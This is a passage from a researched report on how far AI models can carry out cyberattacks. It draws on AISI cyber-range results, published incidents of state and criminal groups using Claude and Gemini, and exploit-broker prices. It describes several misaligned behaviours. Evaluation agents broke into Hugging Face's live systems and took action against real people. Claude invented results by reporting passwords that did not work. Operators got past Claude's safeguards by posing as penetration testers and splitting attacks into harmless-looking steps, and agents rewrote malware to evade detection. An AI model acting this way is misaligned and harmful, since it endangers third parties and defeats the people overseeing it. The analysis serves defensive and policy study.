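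Pwn2Own's delay is shorter, since registration for the Ireland contest closes only five days before it starts. But contestants have a reason to keep a flaw secret until the event, and Trend Micro gives the product's maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Capture-the-flag results come out within days, but they can only reflect models that players can use, so they trail the developers' best models by at least the time between training and release.

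## Can AI carry out a whole network attack by itself?

In a cyber range, the AI has to find its way through a simulated network, take over one machine after another and recover when something fails, whereas a contest entry usually ends once the exploit has run. The fullest public results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023.

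### How The Last Ones works

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. It has about 20 machines on four subnets (separate parts of the network), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Experts built weaknesses into the machines so that each one leads to the next. The attacker starts with a connection to the network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database.

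*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the route's 32 steps into nine milestones. The attacker has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, use them on other machines and work out what unfamiliar programs do. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, but this is a rough estimate, since its first paper on the range gave 14.

During an attempt, the model works without human help on a machine that has the usual hacking tools. It enters a command, reads the result and chooses what to do next. When the record of the attempt gets too long, the testing software condenses it so that the model can continue. The attempt ends when the model reaches the goal or hits its limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's highest limit is 100 million tokens. AISI counts the steps completed, so even failed attempts show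 how far a model can get.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery in a factory or power plant. Part of the attack goes through ordinary IT systems.

### From two steps to all 32

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the oldest, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps. A human would need about six hours for those steps and about eight for the last ten. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three.

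AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI later tested a newer version of the model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Attempts | Token limit | Average steps | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 | 100 million | 16 | 0 |
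| Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 10 | 100 million | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 10 | 100 million | Not given | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 100 million | Not given | 6 |

With only ten attempts, chance could easily explain the rise from three completions to six, because a model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved. The first version got stuck in the ordinary IT part and never completed it, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody had announced a new model in between, so outsiders would not have known about the improvement if AISI hadn't published it.

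### What a larger budget buys

AISI found that models got further when they could use more tokens, with no sign of levelling off at 100 million. Each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens to about 16 with 100 million, a gain of about six. If every further tenfold increase also added six, the model would complete all 32 steps with around 40 billion tokens. AISI paid about $85 for 100 million tokens with this model, so such an attempt would cost about $34,000. This extrapolation goes far beyond anything AISI tested, and the model might get stuck at some step however many tokens it used.

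A state could easily afford that. The $10 million RAND assigns to an OC4 operation would pay for almost 300 such attempts. But a major criminal group with the budget RAND assigns to OC3 could pay for 29, so money alone gives a state little advantage. Spending more also takes no special technical skill. More importantly, public scores understate what a rich attacker can do. An attacker who spends a hundred times as much as AISI on each attempt might get results from today's models that AISI will see only when it tests later ones.

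A large budget also pays for repeated attempts. A model with a 30% chance of finishing an attack has a 97% chance of finishing at least once in ten independent attempts. On a real network, though, the first failure may alert the defenders.

The software around the model matters too. The consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that cheap added software then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. A low score may therefore be due to the set-up rather than the model.

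Attackers who can't get a leading model without its safeguards can use an open-weight one, whose files anyone can download. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. An attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. Across AISI's tests, leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap stayed the same, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview's April results between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its comparison doesn't predict whether they would keep up with that jump.

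### Cyber time horizons

AISI also measures progress with a large set of shorter tasks, each testing a single skill such as attacking a website. A model's cyber time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length means how long a human expert would take. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That estimate assumes 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks like those in AISI's set.

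In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. Data from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months on software tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends.

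In a year, 16 minutes grows to 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months, or to 45 if it doubles every eight months. Reaching eight hours would take almost five doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate. But Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5, and on every attempt it completed all six of AISI's tasks that were longer than eight hours. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the pace, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out.

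That success also means AISI can no longer measure the horizon well. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and without the token limit the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. It has timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

AI could match the technical work of a state's operation much sooner than we would predict by extending the trend. RAND's OC4 operation has 100 people working for a year, or roughly 190,000 hours. Going from 20 hours to 190,000 takes about 13 doublings, which is five years at 4.7 months each. But those hours include many separate tasks that people do side by side, and copies of a model could divide them up in the same way. We also can't use the trend to predict when AI will be able to do things that no task in the set requires, such as staying hidden.

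### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest one so far, which took five months to design, build and secure. AISI planted no way in, so it didn't know of one when the test began.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists its defences. The corporate, management and research systems each have a separate system of accounts. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. The models started without a password for any company account, and their goal was to get administrative control of the research side's Windows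 systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to the end, and an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is probably above about 78%, a much firmer result than April's 3 out of 10. Its median run took 15.4 hours and 73 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

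People spent five months building the range, not attacking it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Some news coverage compared that building time with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

How the models got in may matter more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, particularly the second condition, about novel attacks. The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so it may know things about state hacking that outsiders don't. It titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

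Zero Energy was only partly hardened, though. It had layers of defence but nobody monitoring it, and it lacked software fixes issued from September 2026. AISI had also switched off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. And a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI says the models effectively started with a foothold.

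This helps reconcile AISI's result with Irregular's finding of no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also includes a rare measurement of concealment. The model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. This is only one company's test of two models, but it fits the suspicion that AI can get much better at exploits without getting better at hiding.

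### What the ranges leave out

Some differences between the ranges and a real network make AI look more capable than it is, and others make it look less capable.

| Missing or unrealistic | Where | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| People who watch and respond | All three ranges | AI looks stronger, because nobody locks a stolen account or disconnects a machine |
| Penalties for setting off alarms | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower; in Zero Energy, security software ran but nobody followed up | AI looks stronger, because it can try things that would give it away |
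| Defensive software | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower; partly missing in Zero Energy | AI looks stronger |
| Getting in from outside | All three, though AISI didn't intend this in Zero Energy | AI looks stronger |
| A network with no planted weaknesses | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | AI looks stronger, because a route certainly exists |
| Cloud services, real users and old systems | Zero Energy | Unclear, because there are fewer ways in but also less to search |
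| Internet access | Zero Energy | AI looks weaker, because it can't look anything up |
| Human guidance, better tools and larger budgets | Zero Energy | AI looks weaker than it would with a skilled team behind it |

The lack of defenders probably matters most. If an attack takes 2,000 actions and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a defender look closer, the chance that nobody looks is 14%. A more careful model that cut the risk to 1 in 10,000 per action would have an 82% chance. Both models would get the same score on a range without defenders, and such a range can't test whether a model can stay hidden for months.

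AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". This holds for that network, since more money or a human expert could only help the models. But they might do worse against a company whose staff are watching for attacks.

There is a little evidence about the missing cloud services. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of its own research platform. They found several real problems, including one in the cloud set-up that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI's own staff ran the search, so the results don't show what the models would have found from outside.

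### Break-ins to real systems

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's test agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. The incident shows that AI can get into a real company's live systems without being told to attack that company. The agents got in even though most of their actions failed, so a target can't count on an AI's mistakes to keep it out. The incident is weaker evidence that AI can stay hidden, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack a week after it began.

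Like Claude, models from Google and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of these cases the models used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords. Those cases show that many real systems are easier to enter than Zero Energy, but they add little to what we know about hardened systems.

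### Why RAND's volunteers gained so little

A controlled trial of people using AI seems to contradict the range results. AISI commissioned it from RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave hacking challenges to 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half of them could use AI models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Generally, people with AI were not significantly more likely, statistically, to complete any of three full attacks. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder ones.

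The age of the models explains much of the difference. None of the seven models AISI compared up to February 2026 could finish The Last Ones, so the volunteers were probably using models that couldn't have carried out a long attack for them. The volunteers also had to work around safeguards, whereas AISI switched them off for Zero Energy. Half of the volunteers with AI had a request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups.

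The two tests also measured different things. A volunteer who asks a model for advice still has to understand the answer, type the commands and notice when something goes wrong. When a model works alone for 15 hours, the user only has to set the goal. So even if RAND's result was right, AI could go from giving little help to doing the whole job within one or two generations of models.

RAND's result also does not rule out a moderate gain. A single comparison of all 157 people would have had a margin of error of about 16 percentage points on a task that half of them could do, and the margin would be wider for a smaller group. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not significant either. Novices gained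 most on the first questions, so AI seems to have helped them mainly to get started.

The trial matters less than the ranges for judging whether AI can match a state's hackers, because those hackers are not novices. A trial with expert teams and the Astra models would be more relevant, but AISI did not measure how much those models could help a human attacker.

### How late the results arrive

AISI can publish results within three weeks of testing a model. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and announced the results on 1 December. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since 3 September, so the public waited three months to learn that it could do the same. AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests for part of that time. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous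 capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that it stopped them after agents took action against real people during an evaluation, and resumed most testing around 1 October.

Building the ranges causes a further delay. Zero Energy took five months to make, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Both models succeed every time, so the range can now show only whether later models are faster or cheaper. The next version will test breaking in from outside and moving around inside separately. In April, AISI also planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would be its first to test whether a model can avoid being caught.

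## What do reports of attackers using AI reveal, and whom do they miss?

Nobody was defending AISI's ranges, so the best evidence of how AI performs against defenders comes from real attacks. Reports of these come from AI developers, which can see what their customers ask a model to do, and security firms, which can see what an intruder did inside a victim's network.

### How an attack comes to light

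A developer usually starts with classifiers, programs trained to flag requests that look like misuse. Investigators then look for links between the flagged accounts, ban those accounts and warn the victims. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, and used what it learned to improve its classifiers. Google also uses classifiers and bans against misuse of its Gemini models.

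The developer then decides which cases to publish, and when. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel the company has found, not as typical misuse, so they show what some attackers can do but not how common such attacks are.

A firm that investigates break-ins has the victim's logs, the malware and sometimes the attacker's own server. It can study an attack whichever model the attacker used, but it rarely has the prompts, so it has to infer from the code or the speed of the attack that AI was involved. Google runs Gemini and also owns Mandiant, which companies call in after a break-in. Google's quarterly report on attackers' use of AI combines evidence from both, according to CyberInsider.

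### Claude Code against 30 organisations

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins. If that means four or five, the group broke into about 15% of its targets.

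The operators told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or trying a password. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw that let the attacker send requests through a server, writing an exploit and using it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

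Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, judging by the number and timing of its requests, which peaked at several operations a second. This figure measures AI's share of the labour rather than of the difficulty, and a campaign can still fail because of the few decisions that people make.

AI made this campaign faster and let it attack more targets at once, but the methods were familiar. The operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic describes some of the victims as high-value targets, including major technology companies and government agencies, but they may still have been poorly defended, because Anthropic didn't describe their defences.

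### The criminals' zero-day

In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that the company believes AI helped to build. Criminals planned to use it against many victims. The exploit let them skip the second step of a two-step login on a popular web-based tool for managing computers, but they still needed a valid password. Google warned the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

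Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini, so it had no prompts to examine and inferred AI's involvement from the script, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. These features are fairly good evidence that a model wrote the script, since few criminals would score their own exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google also argues that language models are suited to finding this kind of flaw. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the login rule, and exploiting it doesn't crash the program, so a fuzzer would miss it. Mythos Preview had found similar login flaws by April, so this case mainly shows that criminals were catching up.

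Google also described state groups using AI for more routine work. North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on a program that probably manages a relay network, a set of machines that hides where an attack comes from. Gemini helped with concealment only by writing software for people to use.

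### A Russian espionage group that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the most useful case for judging states. A Russian-speaking group used Claude to spy on Ukrainian and European governments. It targeted more than 20 organisations, took mail records from at least eight, and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic considers the group's methods consistent with those of Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29, which the US government holds responsible for the SolarWinds hack.

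The group got in mostly by deceiving people. Its main method abused a sign-in feature meant for devices without a keyboard. The victim enters a code on a genuine login page and unknowingly signs in the attacker's device. The group also used stolen passwords to take over systems at three or more companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, then tried to infect guests' devices. AI built much of the software, ran commands inside victims' networks and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

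The group also used AI agents to avoid detection. The agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until it went undetected. Evading security products is as easy to practise as writing exploits, because an attacker can see after every attempt whether it worked. Rewriting malware is less useful against an analyst who notices an administrator logging in at three in the morning. Anthropic did not report how long any victim took to notice the group.

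### An exploit workshop and a lone activist

Another case in the same report involves a group probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, with two undergraduates among its members. The group used Claude to find flaws in network appliances, the devices that connect or protect an organisation's network. Claude took the devices' software apart, guessed at possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's lab. It kept working while the members were away, and one such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

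Hardened targets use such devices too, so this case comes closest to the state advantage that RAND called access to zero-days at scale. However, Anthropic calls the findings only "possible" zero-days. It reports attempts to exploit government-owned appliances, but no successes. The group targeted about 50 organisations and got into at least an education company, a retailer's systems and a Southeast Asian government agency's citizen records. The group broke into some networks through weak or stolen passwords.

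The clearest success rate comes from one French-speaking activist, who tracked 42 targets linked to European politics and got into at least 14. With Claude's help, the activist wrote an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites. The exploit created an administrator account without a password and worked on at least four sites. This happened in spring 2026, around the time Google announced the first AI-built zero-day it had noticed, so a "first" in these reports is only the first that one company noticed.

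CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* takes its headline from Anthropic's view that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage. The cases support a narrower claim. One person could handle dozens of victims, which used to take a team, so AI seems to be replacing some of the work of experienced operators as well as exploit writers. But Anthropic notes that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique, and that people directed every step of several of the most serious ones. The activist could work at the scale of a team without being able to break into the systems that only a state can.

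### An attack system that ran unattended

In November 2026 Google announced what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system, which Google named exploit_agent, monitors popular web software for fixes. When one appears, it compares the old and new code, works out what the flaw was, writes an exploit and runs it. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the main targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

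*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google had not seen a fully autonomous system in use two months earlier. The human operators of 2025 had to approve each major step, so exploit_agent is an advance in autonomy, though not against hardened targets, because it relies on N-days. The stolen data on the server shows that some attacks succeeded, but not what share did. Google also found that such systems leave a noisy trail, which fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra had improved much more at exploits than at evasion.

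Google identified the attackers as Russian speakers based on comments in the code, but did not name a group or a state. One comment was an instruction to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like an AI assistant's note to its user, so a model may have written the system as well as run it. If so, the use of Russian is weak evidence of who was behind the attack, because a model can write comments in any language.

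Google also described an intrusion at a US aerospace organisation, which was probably better defended than a typical website. The attacker used CAIRN, a free framework that coordinates several AI agents, but such frameworks automated only separate steps of that attack. Another attacker adapted PentAGI, a similar framework, to scan organisations across Asia.

Some attacks were fast enough to threaten fairly careful organisations. In late August attackers used two zero-days in PaperCut, a program that manages printers. Four days after the flaws became public, another campaign, which probably used language models to write its exploits, hit hundreds of organisations. A company that installed every fix within a week could have been among the victims. In one case the attackers took control of the whole network within minutes.

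The totals in these reports are harder to interpret. Otto gives Google's count of zero-days that attackers used: 22 in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may explain part of the rise, but August could have been an unusual month, and defenders may have become better at noticing zero-days. Counts of exploits are even less reliable. After the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work.

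### The delay between attack and report

The delays below run from the earliest and latest dates each company gave. For the criminals' zero-day, the start date is a guess based on the date of Google's previous report.

| Case | Date of activity or detection | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code campaign | Detected mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | About two months |
| Criminals' zero-day | Probably February to May 2026 | 11 May 2026 | Up to three months |
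| Russian group and Changsha group | Disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Ten days to nine months |
| French-speaking activist | Spring 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Three to six months |
| PentAGI scans in Asia | Late August to early October 2026 | 16 November 2026 | Six to twelve weeks |

These figures understate how far the reports lag behind what AI can do. An attacker may have been active for months before anyone noticed. The attackers in the September report also used models that were older or weaker than the leading ones at the time. Anthropic found no hacking with its Mythos or Fable models in the period up to August 2026, although it had announced Mythos Preview in April. Its safeguards may have kept attackers away from the strongest models, or some attackers may have used them unnoticed.

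### What outsiders can check

Critics complained that the early reports left out the technical details others would need to check their claims. Anthropic's November 2025 report contains no internet addresses, domain names or file fingerprints from the attack. Security teams call such details indicators of compromise and search their own logs for them. Without these details, outsiders had to trust Anthropic about the link to China, the break-ins and the 80–90% figure. When the September 2026 report came out, The National (2026) quoted a social-media user still complaining about claims "that cannot be verified".

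In 2025, Anthropic said it was sharing information with the affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners. Its later report gives the public more to check, including some attackers' internet addresses, domains and Telegram groups. According to an Associated Press story on WDBO's website, the report also includes pieces of malicious code and prompts.

Outsiders can use indicators to confirm that an attack came from a particular address, but not to determine how much of the work AI did. The developer has the most complete record of that, so outsiders would need access to its logs to check the 80–90% figure.

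Other companies' findings can confirm parts of a case. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on the hotel Wi-Fi method, which Microsoft calls CaptiveCrunch. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that seemed to serve Chinese intelligence and were targeting Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The accounts' activity overlapped with that of groups the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. Such findings make it more likely that the attackers were real and correctly identified, but they don't confirm what AI contributed.

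### Whom the reports miss

Many of the attackers in these reports made avoidable mistakes. The owners of exploit_agent left their server exposed to the internet. One account OpenAI banned used an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Malware that Google found in attacks on Ukraine contained useless code as camouflage, but the model had added comments that marked the unused parts.

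A careful state would avoid most of this by running its own model, or an open-weight one, on its own machines. No developer would see its prompts or have an account to ban, so the reports over-represent careless attackers. Suppose 80 careless groups and 20 careful ones use AI for hacking, and developers catch half of the careless groups but only 5% of the careful ones. They would catch 40 careless groups and one careful one. Careful groups would be a fifth of the attackers but only about 2% of the cases.

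Attackers who depend on commercial models can hide too. If they steal a company's access key, their requests look like that company's. One criminal group in Anthropic's report used a stolen key for about three weeks. Others spread their requests over many accounts, or over several developers' models, in which case each developer may see only a few harmless-looking steps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and notes that attackers were increasingly using more than one model.

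The Russian group is a partial exception, since a capable state service apparently used Claude and got caught. It may have accepted the risk to get a better model, because open-weight models still trail the best commercial ones by some months. A service could also use commercial models for routine phishing and keep its own systems for its few most important operations. In RAND's terms, these reports probably reveal more about OC4 operations than about OC5 ones.

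Security firms can report attacks without a developer's logs, but only if they notice the intrusion and recognise AI's part in it. They are more likely to catch noisy automated attacks than quiet ones. If an AI worked as slowly and left as few traces as the best human operators, its attack would look like theirs. Investigators might correctly blame a state without learning that AI had carried out the attack.

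### What silence does and doesn't imply

No public report up to early December 2026 describes a state using AI to breach a target known to be hardened. How much this should lower someone's estimate that a state has done so depends on whether the state would have used a commercial model or run AI on its own machines. Suppose someone gives an 8% chance that a state has done it through a commercial model and a 32% chance that one has done it on its own machines. Suppose also that the public would have heard by now in 60% of cases involving a commercial model, but in only 5% of cases involving the state's own machines. Hearing nothing should then lower the 8% to about 3% and leave the 32% almost unchanged, so the total falls only from 40% to about 36%.

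Silence from one developer is even weaker evidence. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) judged that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, covers scams, covert influence and the targeting of individuals. The company's June and October reports, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, are about influence campaigns. Outsiders can't tell whether state hackers avoid ChatGPT, OpenAI's safeguards stop them, or the company misses such cases or keeps them private.

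A lack of reports about criminals is more informative, because extortionists have to contact their victims, and some publish stolen data to pressure them. One group in Anthropic's September report put more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider on a public website. If a gang could routinely break into hardened companies and demand money, the public would probably hear about it within months, even if the gang ran its own model. A gang that earned more by quietly selling its exploits could stay hidden much longer.

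## Do exploit prices reveal AI's progress?

Anyone with a working exploit can sell it instead of using it. If AI made exploits much easier to write, their prices might fall, which could warn outsiders about an ability no developer had announced. But buyers and sellers keep most prices secret, and AI can push prices up as well as down.

### Who buys exploits

A researcher who finds a zero-day can report it to the software's maker, which may pay a reward under a bug-bounty programme. The researcher can also sell an exploit for it to an exploit broker, a company that buys zero-day exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. Governments need the flaw to stay unfixed, so brokers pay researchers to keep it secret as well as for the code. Fortune (2016) reported that one broker, Exodus Intelligence, offered researchers a possible "quarterly bonus" for keeping quiet.

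Researchers can easily earn nothing for their work. Apple pays only for the first complete report of a flaw. Brokers' customers rarely specify which exploit they want, and they can't inspect one before paying. In *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026), d'Antoine, who runs the offensive security company Margin Research, sums up their requests as "bring me a rock". She notes that the longer an exploit stays on the market, the less likely it is to be useful to the buyer.

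Outsiders can see the maximum rewards that brokers and software makers advertise, but almost never what anyone paid. The researcher gets less than the government pays because the broker takes a commission of about 15–17%, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026). Offers are also hard to compare. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) points out that a flaw, a partial exploit, a full chain and lasting access to a target have different prices.

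### Advertised prices from 2015 to 2025

Brokers generally kept their price lists private until November 2015, when Zerodium published one. BetaNews' *Zerodium reveals price list for zero-day exploits* (2015) called it the first public price tag on hacking. The table shows the highest offers for phones and browsers since then.

| Date | Broker | Highest advertised offers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone $1 million, later cut to $500,000 |
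| 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone $2 million, Chrome $500,000 |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android $2.5 million, iPhone $2 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone $7 million, Android $5 million, Safari $3.5 million, Chrome $3 million; $9 million for a no-click attack by text message |
| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | Any phone, by text message, $20 million |

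Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said of the 2016 increase that prices were "directly linked to the difficulty of making a full chain", according to HotHardware's *Exploit Broker Offers A Whopping $1.5 Million In iOS 10 Bug Bounties*. Apple and Google had made their phones harder to hack. Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* gave the same reason for the rise of January 2019, along with growing demand. When Android exploits overtook iPhone exploits in price that September, CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) suggested that Android's security had improved and that the release of Android 10 had probably also contributed.

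Demand seems to explain much of the later rise. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its offer from $200,000 to $20 million in one step and told researchers this was because of "high demand on the market", according to SecurityWeek. 9to5Mac's *iOS and Android security is driving up the price* reports that the invasion of Ukraine helped raise the price of WhatsApp exploits. Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, had offered at most $3 million in 2019. Cybersecurity Help's *Exploit broker offers millions of dollars for iOS, Android zero-day exploits* lists Crowdfense's 2024 prices by product. Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025) describes a new firm, also in the Emirates, that matched Operation Zero's $20 million offer in the month it was founded.

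AI can't explain these rises. The top iPhone offer rose 14-fold from Zerodium's reduced price in 2015 to Crowdfense's 2024 list, but even in March 2026 Opus 4.6 could rarely write a working exploit for Firefox. Prices have also fallen for reasons other than AI. Zerodium halved its iPhone offer in 2015 after paying for three submissions. In September 2019 it cut its offer for iPhone attacks that need one click, "in accordance with market trends", according to Security Affairs.

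### What buyers really pay

Advertising a huge reward costs a broker nothing unless someone qualifies for it. When Zerodium announced that it had paid $1 million for an iPhone exploit, Schneier on Security's *$1M Bounty for iPhone Hack* (2015) raised the possibility that the story was a publicity stunt. Krebs on Security (July 2026) reported that two convicted felons who had previously set up fake intelligence companies were running IRIS C2, a start-up that advertises million-dollar payouts. IRIS C2's $7 million maximum matches Crowdfense's iPhone offer, but it is weak evidence that anyone would pay that much.

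Low asking prices can be just as misleading. In April 2026 a seller on the dark web offered exclusive rights to an iPhone exploit chain for $17,000 and said it worked 95% of the time, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026). The chain was probably fake, because the buyer could have tried to resell a working one to Crowdfense for up to 400 times as much.

The best public evidence of real payments for exploits comes from a criminal case. Peter Williams worked for a US defence contractor that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the contracts at up to $4 million and the money he received at $1.3 million. He therefore received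 about $160,000 per component, and would have received at most $500,000 per component if the broker had paid everything it promised. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* identifies the broker as Operation Zero and values the first contract at about $240,000.

These sums are far below the $20 million that Operation Zero was advertising for part of that time, though the comparison is not quite fair because Williams sold components, not whole phone chains, and a thief is in a poor position to bargain. But his employer lost $35 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*, so the same eight components were worth $1.3 million, $4 million or $35 million, depending on what we count.

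### How bug bounties changed in 2026

Bug bounties are easier to track, and AI has clearly affected them. Google reports in *Stronger with every update* (2026) that it had received more Chrome bug reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025. It changed its rewards in response. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the basic reward for a Chrome memory flaw is now $500, with more for flaws an attacker can reach and exploit. Researchers noticed that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous size.

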